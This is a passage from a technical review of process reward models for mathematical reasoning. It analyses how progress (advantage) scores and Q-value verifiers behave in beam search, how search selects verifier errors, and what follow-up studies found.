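The training data start with seed rollouts, which are complete solutions whose prefixes supply the examples. Each prefix gets a soft label from further continuations, as in Math-Shepherd. A fixed sampling budget can go toward more seeds, which cover more kinds of prefix, or more continuations per prefix, which make each label more accurate. More seeds worked better on small budgets and more continuations on large ones. The final recipe used 20 continuations per prefix.

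Twenty rollouts per prefix is an improvement on Math-Shepherd's eight, but the labels are still noisy. For a prefix with a true value of 0.3, the standard error is about 0.10. If a step raises the true value from 0.3 to 0.5, the difference between the two labels has a standard error of about 0.15, which is three-quarters of the progress being measured. The verifier can average away some of this noise across similar prefixes, which is presumably one reason to learn Q-values first and subtract them afterwards.

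Setlur and colleagues chose some of their seeds deliberately rather than at random. They looked for prefixes with a high success rate, took failed solutions that began with those prefixes, and ran extra continuations to find the first step after which no attempt succeeded, which they call the first pit. They added every prefix up to the pit to the training data with its estimated value. Verifiers trained this way guided beam search better than ones trained on random seeds, especially when seeds were few.

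The method concentrates the data on the places where solutions go wrong, which is where a search most needs accurate scores. It has two weaknesses that could matter under hard selection. First, a pit may not be a dead end, since a prefix with a 5% success rate fails 20 times in a row 36% of the time. Second, this part of the data stops at the pit, so it contains few examples of what a model writes after a fatal mistake. If a beam search keeps a dead prefix, it will continue extending it, and the verifier will have to score text that is rare in its training data.

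For each base policy, the procedure produced over 300,000 prefixes with estimated Q-values. Each verifier was a pretrained Gemma 9B model, fine-tuned for 20,000 iterations in batches of 32, or roughly two passes through the data, to predict these estimates. It was larger than the smallest base policy and a third of the size of the largest. In the ICLR version, Setlur and colleagues estimate that training takes about ten times as much compute as training an ORM, because a solution has about ten steps to label.

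Most prefixes can fall on one side of a 50% chance of success, so the team sampled equally from those above and below it during training. This helps the network learn about the rarer group, but it can also skew its estimates away from the true frequencies. If successes are rare, training over-represents them, and the network may overestimate the chance of success. A constant bias would do little harm to a ranking by Q-value, but it could do more harm to the best-of-K formula, which treats the network's output as a probability and raises one minus that probability to the fourth power.

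To choose α, the researchers ran beam search with 16 prefixes on held-out problems, trying values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They chose 0.5 for the 2B and 9B models and 0.2 for the 27B model, though every value from 0.2 to 0.6 improved on the Q-value alone for all three. They tuned α with each base policy as its own prover, then kept the same value for every other prover. The base policy's own progress was evidently useful in search, even though it was useless in training.

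The ICLR version adds that an earlier, coarser search started at α = 10 and went down through 5 and 2, but beam search gave a worthwhile gain over outcome rewards alone only at α = 1. Scores made up mostly of progress therefore did not work. Setlur and colleagues went on to test a Q-value with a modest correction, tuned for accuracy at one beam width. They did not choose α to make wide searches safer, and the best value for that purpose could be different.

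### One network behind both terms

The effective reward is the sum of two terms, but with a best-of-K prover both usually come from one network. In the October 2024 version of their paper, Setlur and colleagues say they trained a network to predict Q^π and calculated the prover's values from its output using the formula 1 − (1 − Q^π)^K. This method requires no second network and no rollouts from a second policy.

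A best-of-K bonus can never reverse the order of two steps from the same prefix. The formula always rises with Q^π, so the step with the higher estimated Q-value also gets the higher bonus. If the network scores a bad step above a good one from the same prefix, the effective reward also ranks the bad step higher.

A new error at the current step can distort the score more than it would in a ranking by Q-value. Suppose the network correctly estimates a prefix's chance of success at 0.05, and the next step leaves the true chance unchanged but the network estimates it at 0.10. A ranking by Q-value overrates this step by 0.05. With a best-of-4 prover and α = 0.5, the same error also adds 0.16 of false progress, which makes the effective reward too high by 0.13. Real improvements at that level are magnified in the same way, so the ranking among unpromising prefixes need not change. However, an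 overrated step on an unpromising prefix can more easily outrank an accurately scored step on a better one.

The best-of-K prover in effect varies α with the base policy's Q-value. For steps with a Q-value near zero, using best-of-4 with α = 0.5 is roughly equivalent to weighting the base policy's own progress by 2. At a Q-value of 0.7, the equivalent weight is about 0.05. The prover therefore directs exploration towards prefixes from which the base policy is unlikely to succeed and leaves promising ones to be ranked by Q-value. However, all of the prover's information comes from the same network that supplies the Q-value term.

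The ICLR version describes the procedure more generally, as training verifiers for both Q^π and Q^μ. A second verifier is necessary when the prover is a different language model, and the team ran some searches with one Gemma model as prover for another. In *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) built a version with a separate prover as a baseline for their own labelling method. They estimated Q-values with 8 rollouts from Qwen3-8B-Base and progress with 4 rollouts from a much smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B-Math, then trained a PRM on the combined score. In this version the bonus adds information from a second model and can reorder steps that share a prefix. Compared with plain rollout labels, the extra prover raised labelling time by 17% and more than doubled the number of generated tokens. The progress estimates were also very noisy. With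 4 rollouts on each side of a step, an estimate of a real progress of 0.20 has a standard error of about 0.34.

Even with a single network, subtracting its earlier estimate may remove some of its errors. Setlur and colleagues took solutions written by their 9B base policy and used a threshold on a score to predict, at each step, whether the final answer would be right. The effective reward with a best-of-4 prover made fewer mistakes than the Q-value alone at every step, most clearly at the early ones. No score could beat an exact Q-value at this task, so the learned one must have been misranking prefixes. One explanation for the improvement is that the network's errors persist from one prefix to the next, so subtraction cancels part of them. For instance, it might overrate every attempt at a certain kind of problem. This result is the most direct hint in the work that progress scores might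 be harder to exploit. But the researchers measured it on solutions that the base policy wrote unaided, whereas a wide search picks out the unusual solutions that the verifier scores highest.

Progress plays no part in the choice of the final answer. During the search, the base policy writes three candidate next steps for every prefix in the beam, and the search uses the effective reward to choose which to keep. Once every solution in the beam is complete, the October 2024 version uses the Q-value network again, now as an outcome scorer, and returns the solution with the highest score. The same network that helped keep a flawed solution in the beam therefore also scores it at the end. In the ICLR version, a separately trained ORM makes the final choice, though Setlur and colleagues report that the Q-value network works about as well. If either scorer overrates a wrong solution, the search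 will return it unless the beam also holds a correct one with a higher score.

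## What theory says about errors in progress scores

Joo and Klabjan give the most direct account of how step-level search selects its verifier's mistakes. Their model covers verifiers that estimate how promising a prefix is. It does not cover progress scores, but much of it extends to them with a little algebra. The calculations for progress scores below are new, derived from the definitions rather than taken from published work.

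### How selection finds a verifier's mistakes

The model splits the score of a prefix into its true value, a bounded bias that is fixed for that prefix, and random noise. Each candidate's noise is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Bias and noise may shrink but never grow as the solution gets longer, because early steps are harder to judge.

Consider first a greedy search, which keeps one prefix per round. A round offers N⁺ viable candidates and N⁻ non-viable ones, and the search fails if some non-viable candidate outscores every viable one. Theorem 1 puts a floor under the probability of this. It picks a cutoff and asks how often all the viable candidates stay below it while at least one non-viable candidate gets above it. The best choice of cutoff gives

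P(failure) ≥ max over a of Φ(a)^N⁺ · [1 − Φ(a + γ)^N⁻]

where Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a. The quantity γ is the normalised gap: the largest lead of any viable candidate over any non-viable one, counting true value and bias but not noise, divided by σ. A verifier with twice the noise therefore needs twice the gap to be equally safe.

Suppose a round has one viable candidate and 15 non-viable ones, with a gap of two noise standard deviations. The bound is largest near a = −0.5, where its two factors are 0.309 and 0.646, so the search fails in that round with probability at least 0.20. A greedy search cannot return to a viable prefix after leaving one, so the chances of surviving each round multiply. Over ten such rounds, the probability of failure is at least 1 − 0.80¹⁰, or about 0.89.

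The actual risk of failure is higher, because the theorem covers only some of the ways to fail. If all 15 non-viable candidates are exactly two standard deviations behind, numerical integration gives a failure probability of 0.41 per round and over 0.99 across ten rounds.

A beam is more forgiving. To empty a beam of width w of viable prefixes, at least w non-viable candidates must outscore every viable one. Joo and Klabjan adjust the bound accordingly, replacing the chance of one outlier with the chance of at least w. The table applies their formulas, and the exact calculation, to four kinds of round with γ = 2:

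| Viable candidates | Non-viable candidates | Prefixes kept | Lower bound on failure | Failure if every gap is exactly 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 15 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 47 | 1 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 45 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.23 |

Keeping four prefixes cuts the floor from 0.20 to 0.05, which still compounds to about 0.40 over ten rounds.

The last two rows both triple the number of candidates. Failure becomes more likely if the extra candidates are all non-viable, but less likely if one in 16 is still viable, even though three times as many non-viable candidates could get a high score by luck. Joo and Klabjan likewise say that the benefit of width depends on whether the gain in viable candidates outweighs the growth in outliers. Their second theorem also accounts for rounds in which the base policy offers no viable candidate, where no scorer can help. If one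 step in 16 is viable on average, this happens in 36% of rounds with 16 samples and 5% of rounds with 48.

As with best-of-N, independent noise can make wider search worse only if viable steps are very scarce. Bias is more dangerous. In the greedy example, a bias that overrates all non-viable candidates by one standard deviation halves the gap and raises the exact failure probability from 0.41 to 0.74. A bias that closes the gap raises that probability to 15 in 16. Joo and Klabjan say their noise assumption isn't meant to cover errors that similar prefixes share, which they handle separately by changing the selection rule. For progress scores, these shared errors matter most, because a parent prefix and its continuation have nearly all their text in common.

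### Steps that share a prefix

A best-of-K bonus computed from the Q-value network never reorders steps that share a prefix. Greedy search with this kind of PAV therefore makes the same choices as greedy search with the Q-value network. Theorem 1 applies to it unchanged, and in the example it fails in the same 41% of rounds. With a wider beam, the bonus can change how many continuations of each prefix the beam keeps, but the beam still keeps the ones that the Q-value network ranks highest for that prefix.

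A separately trained prover can reorder siblings, and the benefit depends on how much the two verifiers' errors differ. Suppose both verifiers' scores have the same gap between viable and non-viable steps and equally large, independent errors. With α = 0.5, combining them multiplies the gap by 1.5 and the noise by √1.25, so the normalised gap grows by 34%. In the greedy example it rises from 2 to 2.68, and the exact failure probability drops from 0.41 to 0.20. This substantial gain comes from averaging two scorers. Adding the prover's Q-value instead of its advantage would rank siblings identically.

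The gain disappears if the two verifiers make identical errors. For the same gap, it becomes a loss if the prover's errors are independent of the base verifier's and more than about 2.2 times as large. Setlur and colleagues fine-tuned all their verifiers from one pretrained Gemma 9B model, so the verifiers' errors probably overlap somewhat, but they did not measure the overlap.

### Adding up progress along a path

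If a search adds up the progress made at every step of a solution, the intermediate estimates and their errors cancel, but the error in the latest estimate remains in full. Since every prefix in the beam started from the same problem, ranking by total progress is the same as ranking by the latest Q-value. A progress score changes which prefixes the beam keeps only because the search ranks them by their most recent increment, without adding the earlier ones.

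This is awkward for the theory that favors advantages, because that theory concerns totals. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* relies on a standard identity: when another policy generates a solution, its step advantages under a policy μ add up, on average, to its success rate minus μ's. The policy with the highest average total therefore also succeeds most often. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) also states the general condition using cumulative action values. A process reward preserves the best behaviour only if ranking actions by those values never reverses their order by outcome, and isolated step scores don't determine whether this holds. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) uses the reward-shaping theorem to reach a similar conclusion for the advantage of an optimal policy, again for a policy that maximises the sum.

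One of these results, Theorem 6 of *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, does allow for verifier error. It assumes that the learned advantage has a mean squared error of at most ε on the training distribution. A policy that maximises the learned reward then falls short of the best possible policy by at most 2H√(Cε), plus any shortfall in the optimisation. H is the number of steps, and C measures coverage as the largest factor by which any policy could visit a step more often than it appears in the training data.

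The guarantee is weak for reasoning traces. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1 or more rules nothing out. With ten steps and perfect coverage (C = 1), a typical error of 0.05 per step brings the bound to 1. Coverage is far from perfect in a search, because a greedy search that picks the best of four candidates at each of ten steps can make a trace up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the base policy. With a C of a million, the typical error would have to be below about 0.00005 to keep the bound under 1. C also has to cover every other possible policy, and it can grow exponentially with trace length because each prefix contains its whole history.

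Theorem 7 in the same work gives a problem in which the policy that maximises summed Q-values loses at least a third of the achievable reward. Summing Q-values rewards a policy for remaining in promising positions as well as for finishing. This is a good reason not to train on summed Q-values, but it has little bearing on ordinary beam search, which ranks prefixes by their latest Q-value, not the sum.

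### Inherited errors and new ones

Consider five candidates from different prefixes, scored with a best-of-4 prover from the same network and α = 0.5:

| Candidate | Estimate before the step | Estimate after the step | Effective reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead end that the network has overrated for some time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Sound step forward | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.650 |
| Bad step that the network newly overrates | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.674 |
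| Sound prefix, holding steady | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.600 |
| Recovery from an earlier mistake | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.707 |

In the first two rows, the subtraction corrects the ranking. The overrated dead end has a higher Q-value than the sound step, 0.60 to 0.55. The dead end was already overrated before the latest step, so it gets no bonus, and the effective reward ranks the sound step higher.

The next two rows show the opposite case. The network correctly scores a poor prefix at 0.20 but wrongly scores its continuation at 0.50. Ranking by Q-value would avoid the mistake by keeping the sound prefix, which scores 0.60. The effective reward ranks the bad step higher because the error inflates both its promise and its progress. If the step really leaves the chance of success at 0.20, the network has to overrate it by 0.40 for it to beat the sound prefix on Q-value, but by only about 0.24 on effective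 reward.

The dead end and the sound, steady prefix receive identical scores because the network's estimates for them are identical. A progress bonus cannot lower the scores of old overestimates without also lowering the score of every good solution whose latest step made little progress. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on which of the two is more common among the candidates, and that could differ between an easy problem that the model has nearly finished and a hard one that it has barely started.

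The protection against old errors is also brief. In the following round, the sound step's prefix starts at 0.55. Unless its next step raises the estimate to about 0.59, a dead end still at 0.60 ranks above it again. A false bonus for a new error also lasts only one round, but that is long enough for the search to delete the sound prefix permanently.

The distortion in the last row can occur without any verifier error. Suppose a solution at 0.60 takes a wrong turn that cuts its chance of success to 0.30, then corrects the mistake and returns to 0.60. The recovery step earns a bonus of 0.107 and outscores a prefix that has stayed at 0.70. The wrong turn brought an equal penalty, which would cancel the bonus, but the search doesn't add the two together. A narrow beam would usually drop the solution after the wrong turn, when its effective reward is only 0.193. Because a wide beam is more likely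 to keep it, this distortion may well become more common as the search widens.

### When subtraction removes noise and when it adds it

Whether new or inherited errors dominate is a question about how strongly the network's errors correlate from one prefix to the next. If the errors before and after a step both have variance σ² and their correlation is ρ, the error in their difference has variance

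2σ²(1 − ρ)

When the errors in two estimates have a correlation of ρ = 0.9, the difference between the estimates is less than half as noisy as a single estimate. With ρ = 0.5 it is equally noisy, and with independent errors it is 41% noisier.

The effective reward is different, because it keeps the Q-value and adds the difference. When the base policy is its own prover, the variance of the error works out at

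σ²[1 + 2α(1 + α)(1 − ρ)]

This variance is never smaller than σ². An inherited overestimate stays in the Q-value term in full, and subtraction can at most keep the bonus from adding to it. With α = 0.5, the effective reward is 7% noisier than the Q-value alone at ρ = 0.9, 32% noisier at ρ = 0.5 and 58% noisier with independent errors.

The bonus adds noise, but it also adds information about progress. Joo and Klabjan's normalised gap offers a way to weigh the two. A dead prefix has a true Q-value of zero and stays there, so its true progress is also zero. Suppose a viable step raises the chance of success from 0.10 to 0.20. Its lead over the dead prefix is 0.20 by Q-value and 0.25 by effective reward. That 25% increase outweighs the added noise only if the correlation ρ is above about 0.63. For a smaller improvement, from 0.15 to 0.20, ρ must exceed about 0.82. If a step is necessary but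 routine and leaves the chance unchanged, its lead is the same by both measures, so the effective reward is the worse guide whenever ρ is below 1.

Joo and Klabjan draw fresh noise in each round, so in the noise part of their model the correlation ρ between errors before and after a step is zero, and any error that persists belongs to the bias. If all the error is fresh noise, the earlier score is a second measurement of nearly the same quantity, so it should be averaged with the current score rather than subtracted from it. More generally, suppose the true values before and after a step have equal variance and correlation r, and the errors have equal variance and correlation ρ. The best linear predictor of the current true value then gives the earlier score a weight proportional to r − ρ. Subtraction is therefore right only when ρ exceeds r, meaning that the network's errors persist more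 strongly than the true values do.

That condition could well hold, since the real chance of success can change sharply at a single good or bad line. It would also fit Setlur and colleagues' finding that the effective reward gave better predictions on unaided solutions. The match with this model is only rough, though, because their best-of-4 prover is not linear.

Search changes the mix of errors. Sampling many steps and keeping those with the highest effective reward favors steps where the estimate has just jumped, and some of those jumps are mistakes. The selected steps will therefore tend to have newer errors than an average solution, so a correlation measured on solutions generated without search probably overstates how much subtraction helps in a wide search.

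A best-of-4 bonus has most weight at low Q-values, so most of the noise it adds falls on unpromising prefixes, the ones it is meant to help. With α = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5, the effective reward is more than twice as noisy as the Q-value when the Q-value is near 0.1, but only about 3% noisier when it is near 0.7.

In beam search, all the steps from a prefix share its earlier estimate, so a single error in that estimate shifts all their scores together. Suppose the network scores a prefix at 0.20 when the right figure is 0.40, and then correctly scores its three continuations at 0.40. Each continuation gets an effective reward of 0.54 and outranks a sound prefix that is steady at 0.50. The protection that Joo and Klabjan attribute to a wider beam depends on several separate errors having to coincide, but with progress scores, one error in the parent can produce three of those errors at once.

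### What the prover theorem covers

Setlur and colleagues support their advice on choosing a prover with a theorem about one small update to the base policy, in which the probability of each step grows in proportion to exp(η(Q^π + A^μ)), where η is a small learning rate. Theorem 3.1 states that the base policy's average success rate then improves by at least a constant times

η · [average variance of A^μ + average of A^μ · A^π]

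with both averages taken over prefixes and over the steps that the base policy proposes. The two terms correspond to the two requirements for a complementary prover.

The printed proof appears to contain a sign error. An intermediate line implies that the improvement is at least the prover advantage collected by the old policy minus that collected by the new one, and the next line has the two the other way round. Working out the small update directly gives a contribution from each prefix of

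η · [variance of A^π + average of A^μ · A^π]

so the variance that appears on its own is the base policy's, not the prover's.

The earlier example of two equally likely steps shows the difference. The base policy succeeds 2% of the time after the first step and 10% after the second, while the prover succeeds 30% and 70% of the time. Without the prover, the bracket is 0.0016. The prover raises it to 0.0096, six times as much. If the prover's success rates are reversed, the bracket is −0.0064, because the update shifts probability towards the worse step. The published expression would still be positive for the reversed prover, at 0.032. The practical advice should therefore be narrower, because a prover that separates steps widely is useful to the extent that it puts them in the right order.

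Both forms of the theorem use exact values of Q^π and A^μ for every possible step. Setlur and colleagues also point out that replacing the prover's advantages with its Q-values leaves the idealised update unchanged because, as with siblings in a beam, the two differ by a constant at each prefix. They therefore describe the analysis as separate from the question of whether process rewards should be advantages or Q-values. The choice did matter in their training runs, which they attribute to advantages giving less variable updates when a model samples only some of the possible steps.

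The theorem assumes exact values, so there are no overrated steps for a search to find. It can therefore inform the choice of prover, but it doesn't show how a progress score behaves when the verifier is wrong.

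## Search experiments with progress scores in mathematics

Setlur and colleagues tested search with learned progress scores on the MATH benchmark, using their three fine-tuned Gemma models. Their main experiments used a best-of-4 prover, three samples per prefix and beams of 2 to 128 prefixes. They repeated each search five times on 500 test problems.

### Gains over best-of-N

The headline results compare this search with best-of-N, in which an ORM picks one of N complete solutions. The PAV search was more accurate for all three models. It also matched the accuracy of best-of-128 with less computation, but the paper has two sets of figures for the saving:

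| Base policy | Accuracy gain | Compute saving marked on the plots | Compute saving in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 10% | 5 times | 10 times |
| Gemma 9B | 10% | 2 times | 10 times |
| Gemma 27B | 8% | 1.5 times | 5 times |

The accuracy gains appear to be in percentage points. With 500 problems, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 points, so gains of 8 to 10 points are probably real.

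The compute figures are harder to reconcile. The abstract and conclusion give 1.5 to 5 times, while a section heading gives 5 to 10 times, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Counting the three samples per prefix in only one set of figures wouldn't account for it, because the two columns would then differ by a factor of three for every model, and they differ by factors of 2, 5 and about 3.3. According to the text, the higher figures also already include the extra sampling. The lower figures are safer to quote because they match the plots.

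Even the lower figures may overstate the method's efficiency, because the stated accounting includes only the compute used for sampling. Each verifier has 9 billion parameters, so processing a solution takes more compute than generating one with the 2B policy. In Setlur and colleagues' training runs, the verifier reprocessed every prefix from the beginning, which for a solution with ten equal steps amounts to 5.5 complete passes. A fivefold reduction in sampling from best-of-128 leaves about 26 solutions' worth of text, but verifying it this way would require as much compute as 141 complete passes, against 128 for an ORM of the same size. Storing the verifier's earlier computations would avoid this repeated processing.

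A comparison with best-of-N also changes both the search procedure and the scorer. To separate the two for the 9B model, Setlur and colleagues used a PAV to choose among finished solutions, ranking each by its lowest step score. At N = 128, this beat the ORM by about 4 points without step-level search, so part of the gain over best-of-N could come from better scoring of complete solutions.

### The same search with Q-values alone

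In the most informative experiment, Setlur and colleagues ran the same beam search on the 9B model, ranking prefixes by either the effective reward or the Q-value alone, at widths of up to 256. They report that the effective reward was eight times as compute-efficient. Extending a prefix takes about the same compute in either search, so a search with 16 prefixes ranked by effective reward would match one with 128 ranked by Q-value.

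This small change has a large effect. In the October 2024 version of the method, Setlur and colleagues use one network for both terms, so the gain must come from how the search divides its places among continuations of different prefixes. It can't come from a better-trained verifier or from reordering steps that share a prefix.

One possible reason is that subtraction removes some of the network's persistent errors, as the prediction test on unaided solutions suggested. In that test, however, the researchers set one threshold per step for each score and applied it to solutions from all the test problems. A score can do well on such a test partly because it reflects how hard each problem is. That doesn't help rank the prefixes in a beam, because they all belong to the same problem.

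Setlur and colleagues also tested whether any bonus for variety would help, even one that didn't measure progress. They adapted a heuristic from AlphaLLM, an earlier tree-search method, to beam search. It adds a bonus to the continuations of a prefix when at least one of the three sampled steps changes the estimated chance of success by a large amount, in either direction. The PAV search was again eight times as efficient. The result, which they call preliminary, suggests that a bonus for large changes works less well than one that depends on whether the change is an improvement.

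Neither eightfold figure shows that PAV search can use a wider beam than Q-value search before it stops improving. If both searches gained two points each time the beam doubled, and PAV search was always six points ahead, it would reach any given accuracy with an eighth of the beam width, even though both improved at the same rate. The ratio could also be eight if Q-value search had levelled off and PAV search had not. Setlur and colleagues don't discuss whether the accuracy of either search levels off or falls at its widest beam settings.

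The paper's other figures for the 9B model conflict on whether Q-value search needs more computation than best-of-N. If PAV search is twice as efficient as best-of-N and eight times as efficient as Q-value search, then Q-value search needs four times as much computation as best-of-N. That would resemble the PaLM experiments, in which beam search often did worse than best-of-N at large budgets. If PAV search is instead ten times as efficient as best-of-N, as the text says, Q-value search needs slightly less computation than best-of-N. Both calculations assume that the ratios refer to about the same accuracy, which the paper does not establish.

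### Coverage and the pressure of selection

Coverage tests more directly whether a search discards good prefixes. Setlur and colleagues report that PAV search covered more problems than either Q-value search or repeated sampling, in a plot that extends to 128 solutions. They attribute this result to the 9B model in the text, but the plot's title names the 2B model. The plotted values, roughly 20% to 40%, fit the 2B model better.

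The best evidence for the safety claim in the PAV experiments is how PAV search compares with sampling at large numbers of solutions. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, value-guided search had already fallen slightly behind sampling at eight solutions. If PAV search stays ahead of sampling at much larger numbers, its pruning does less damage.

The two experiments widened the search differently, though. Setlur and colleagues sampled three continuations per prefix at every width, so the search always kept one candidate in three, and a wider beam did not make the selection stricter. Yu and colleagues kept only one in eight, and in their separate test of stricter selection, coverage did not improve. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test with a PAV, so it is unclear how much of the better coverage comes from the score and how much from the looser selection. The Q-value search in the same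 plot is a fairer comparison because it also kept one candidate in three.

Counting only finished solutions also favors beam search in the comparison with repeated sampling. With equal compute, a beam of 32 would be compared with about 96 samples.

Verifier error still limited the widest searches. Setlur and colleagues compared ways of collecting the verifier's training data, using a beam of 128 prefixes, and found that accuracy depended on the method. They kept the base policy, the search and the score formula the same, so the differences came from the quality of the verifier's estimates. They did not repeat the comparison with Q-value search, so the results don't show whether progress scores tolerate poor labels better than Q-values do.

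Setlur and colleagues did not compare the scores of the solutions that the search chose with those solutions' real chances of success, so they would not have noticed if scores rose while accuracy stayed flat or fell. They also did not complete the discarded prefixes to see which were viable. All the problems came from MATH, the benchmark they had also used to train the policies and verifiers. Cinquin and colleagues found that a PRM's scores were less reliable on unfamiliar problem sets, and it is still unknown whether progress scores are more reliable there.

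### Which provers helped

For the 2B model, Setlur and colleagues compared best-of-K provers with K set to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Best-of-4 gave the highest accuracy at every beam width tested, up to 128. If its lead had depended on errors that a wider search could exploit, another prover might have overtaken it as the beam grew. But the ranking could also have held if all the provers were exploitable to a similar degree.

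They attribute the poor result for best-of-32 to progress scores near zero. That fits promising prefixes, but the 2B model fails most MATH problems, and on unpromising prefixes the same prover magnifies progress. With α = 0.5, the slope of the best-of-K formula gives the base policy's own progress these weights:

| Base policy's Q-value | Weight with best-of-4 | Weight with best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
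| 0.01 | 1.9 | 11.7 |
| 0.05 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

Values of α of 2 and above gave no worthwhile improvement in search, so best-of-32 may fail partly because it puts too much weight on progress from nearly hopeless prefixes, where a small network error produces a large bonus. A fairer comparison would tune α separately for each prover.

Setlur and colleagues also used the three Gemma models as provers for one another. The 9B model was the best prover for the 2B policy, and the 27B model was the best for the 9B policy. For the 27B policy, the weaker 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself. They interpret this as support for complementary provers.

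In all three cases, the best prover was a different model from the base policy. The benefit could therefore come from averaging two scorers rather than from measuring progress. A control that added the second model's Q-value instead of its progress would help separate these explanations. The experiments all used a beam of 16, so they don't show whether a separate prover's ability to reorder steps that share a prefix helps in a wide search.

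### Few independent tests

Other groups have tested parts of the idea, but none of the tests described here repeats the wide beam searches. The closest reimplementation is a baseline that Lee and colleagues built for comparison with their own labelling method. They labelled every step of 80,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems with ordinary rollouts, with the PAV formula and with their own method, which needs no rollouts. Their method measures how much a step raises the probability a language model gives the correct answer, compared with plausible wrong ones. A hybrid version uses a rollout label for the first step and the new method for the rest.

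They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each set of labels and used it to choose among eight solutions to each of 500 MATH problems. They also tested step-level judgement on ProcessBench, which measures whether a verifier finds the first mistake, and PRMBench, which covers a wider range of faults such as redundancy and circular logic.

| Labels | MATH, best of 8 | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
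|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts | 45.4 | 27.7 | 38.8 |
| PAV | 47.2 | 36.6 | 49.6 |
| Lee and colleagues' method | 48.2 | 34.6 | 58.8 |
| Hybrid | 49.4 | 36.8 | 60.7 |

PAV labels improved the detection of faulty steps. On ProcessBench, the gain over ordinary rollout labels ranged from 4.2 points on the difficult Omni-MATH set to 16.6 points on grade-school problems. Lee and colleagues also measured how reliably the verifier ranks correct steps above incorrect ones, but only on ProcessBench's MATH problems. The score was almost the same for PAV labels (0.757) and ordinary ones (0.759). Search depends on ranking, so this result gives reason to doubt that the large gains in error detection would carry over to beam search.

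The gain in choosing solutions was only 1.8 points, or nine problems out of 500. This means little because results on this test are erratic. In one of Lee and colleagues' further experiments, using rollout labels for the first three steps instead of the first two raised accuracy from 47.0% to 56.6%.

Lee and colleagues also chose solutions by averaging the step scores, which limits the effect of progress because the progress terms mostly cancel. With exact scores, ten steps and α = 0.5, the progress bonus adds at most 0.05 to a solution's average. Any improvement from PAV labels would then have to come mainly from their effect on what the verifier learned. They also trained a control verifier on labels that were random after the first step, and its choices became worse as the number of candidates grew. This confirms that selecting among more candidates can amplify the errors in a bad score,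 but it doesn't show whether progress labels reduce the effect.

In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested progress labels in a step-level search. They ran 16 rollouts from each step of solutions written by Qwen2.5 models and used the results to label the step good or bad. Under one rule, they labeled a step good if any rollout succeeded. Under another, they labeled it good if its effective reward, calculated with the PAV formula, was above zero.

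Both rules accept any step that maintains or improves a nonzero chance of success, and both reject a step after which every rollout fails. They differ only when a step leaves some chance of success but lowers it steeply, which the PAV rule alone rejects. With α = 0.5 and a best-of-4 prover, the PAV rule would reject a step from a prefix with a 50% chance of success if the chance dropped below about 19%. It would still accept a step that lowered the chance from 60% to 55%.

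During search, the policy wrote one segment of a solution at a time. A judge accepted the segment or rejected it, and after a rejection the policy tried again, up to five times. Xiong and colleagues used two kinds of judge: a plain classifier, and a model that they trained by reinforcement learning to reason about the segment before giving a verdict. The table shows accuracy on MATH and on 1,000 held-out problems from NuminaMath, a larger collection:

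| Model size and judge | MATH, any-success labels | MATH, PAV labels | Held-out, any-success labels | Held-out, PAV labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, classifier | 47.7 | 47.4 | 19.1 | 19.6 |
| 1.5B, reasoning judge | 51.4 | 52.1 | 19.8 | 21.2 |
| 7B, classifier | 74.8 | 76.9 | 44.4 | 46.1 |
| 7B, reasoning judge | 77.5 | 78.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 |

PAV labels did better in seven of the eight comparisons, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The consistency is encouraging, but three of the four judges with PAV labels also rejected more text than their counterparts, which gave the policy more computation. A simpler rule, based on the ratio of the success rate after a step to the rate before it, worked about as well overall, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on the best-of-K formula.

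This kind of search is also hard to over-optimise because it takes the first segment that passes rather than looking for the highest score. Suppose one proposal in five is sound, and the judge passes 90% of sound proposals and 20% of faulty ones. About 53% of accepted segments will then be sound, whether the policy has five attempts or five hundred. More attempts only make the policy less likely to run out before a segment passes. The experiment shows that progress labels can improve a judge, but it puts them under much less pressure than a wide beam would.

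In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied the strictness of a progress label. They trained a 7B verifier that reasons and runs code before judging a step, and tested it on ProcessBench. The verifier scored 73.2 with labels that ignored progress and accepted a step if any rollout succeeded. Requiring a step to preserve at least 80% of the earlier chance of success raised the score to 75.2, but requiring it to preserve all of that chance lowered the score to 72.3, below the score without a progress requirement.

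Noisy estimates are a likely reason for the drop. Zhao and colleagues used between 32 and 128 rollouts per step, far more than most groups, but a sound step that leaves the chance of success unchanged will still appear to reduce it nearly half the time. The strict rule would then mark many routine steps as mistakes. An 80% threshold ignores small apparent losses and still catches steep ones. In both this experiment and Xiong and colleagues' search, progress labels helped when they flagged steps that greatly reduced the chance of success. PAV search needs more accurate estimates because it also uses small differences in progress to decide which prefixes to keep.

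## Q-value rankings and less noisy value estimates

Progress scores change what the verifier measures. Other researchers still score a prefix by its absolute value, but try to improve the verifier's training, either by teaching it to rank the values correctly or by reducing the noise in its labels. If search mainly exploits ordinary estimation errors, these methods might reduce the problem without the noise that comes from subtracting two estimates.

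### The order that values should follow

*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings*, by Wendi Li and Yixuan Li, introduces the Process Q-value Model (PQM). Ordinary PRMs are trained to classify each step separately as right or wrong. The first and last correct steps of a solution both have a target of 1, although a model that has reached the last step has fewer chances left to go wrong. The training loss also never compares two steps, so a verifier can do well on average and still score a mistake almost as high as the correct step before it.

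Li and Li define Q-values under an ideal policy. They assume that, after a correct prefix, this policy is much more likely to write a correct step than a wrong one, and that it is more likely to reach the right answer from a correct prefix than from a wrong one.

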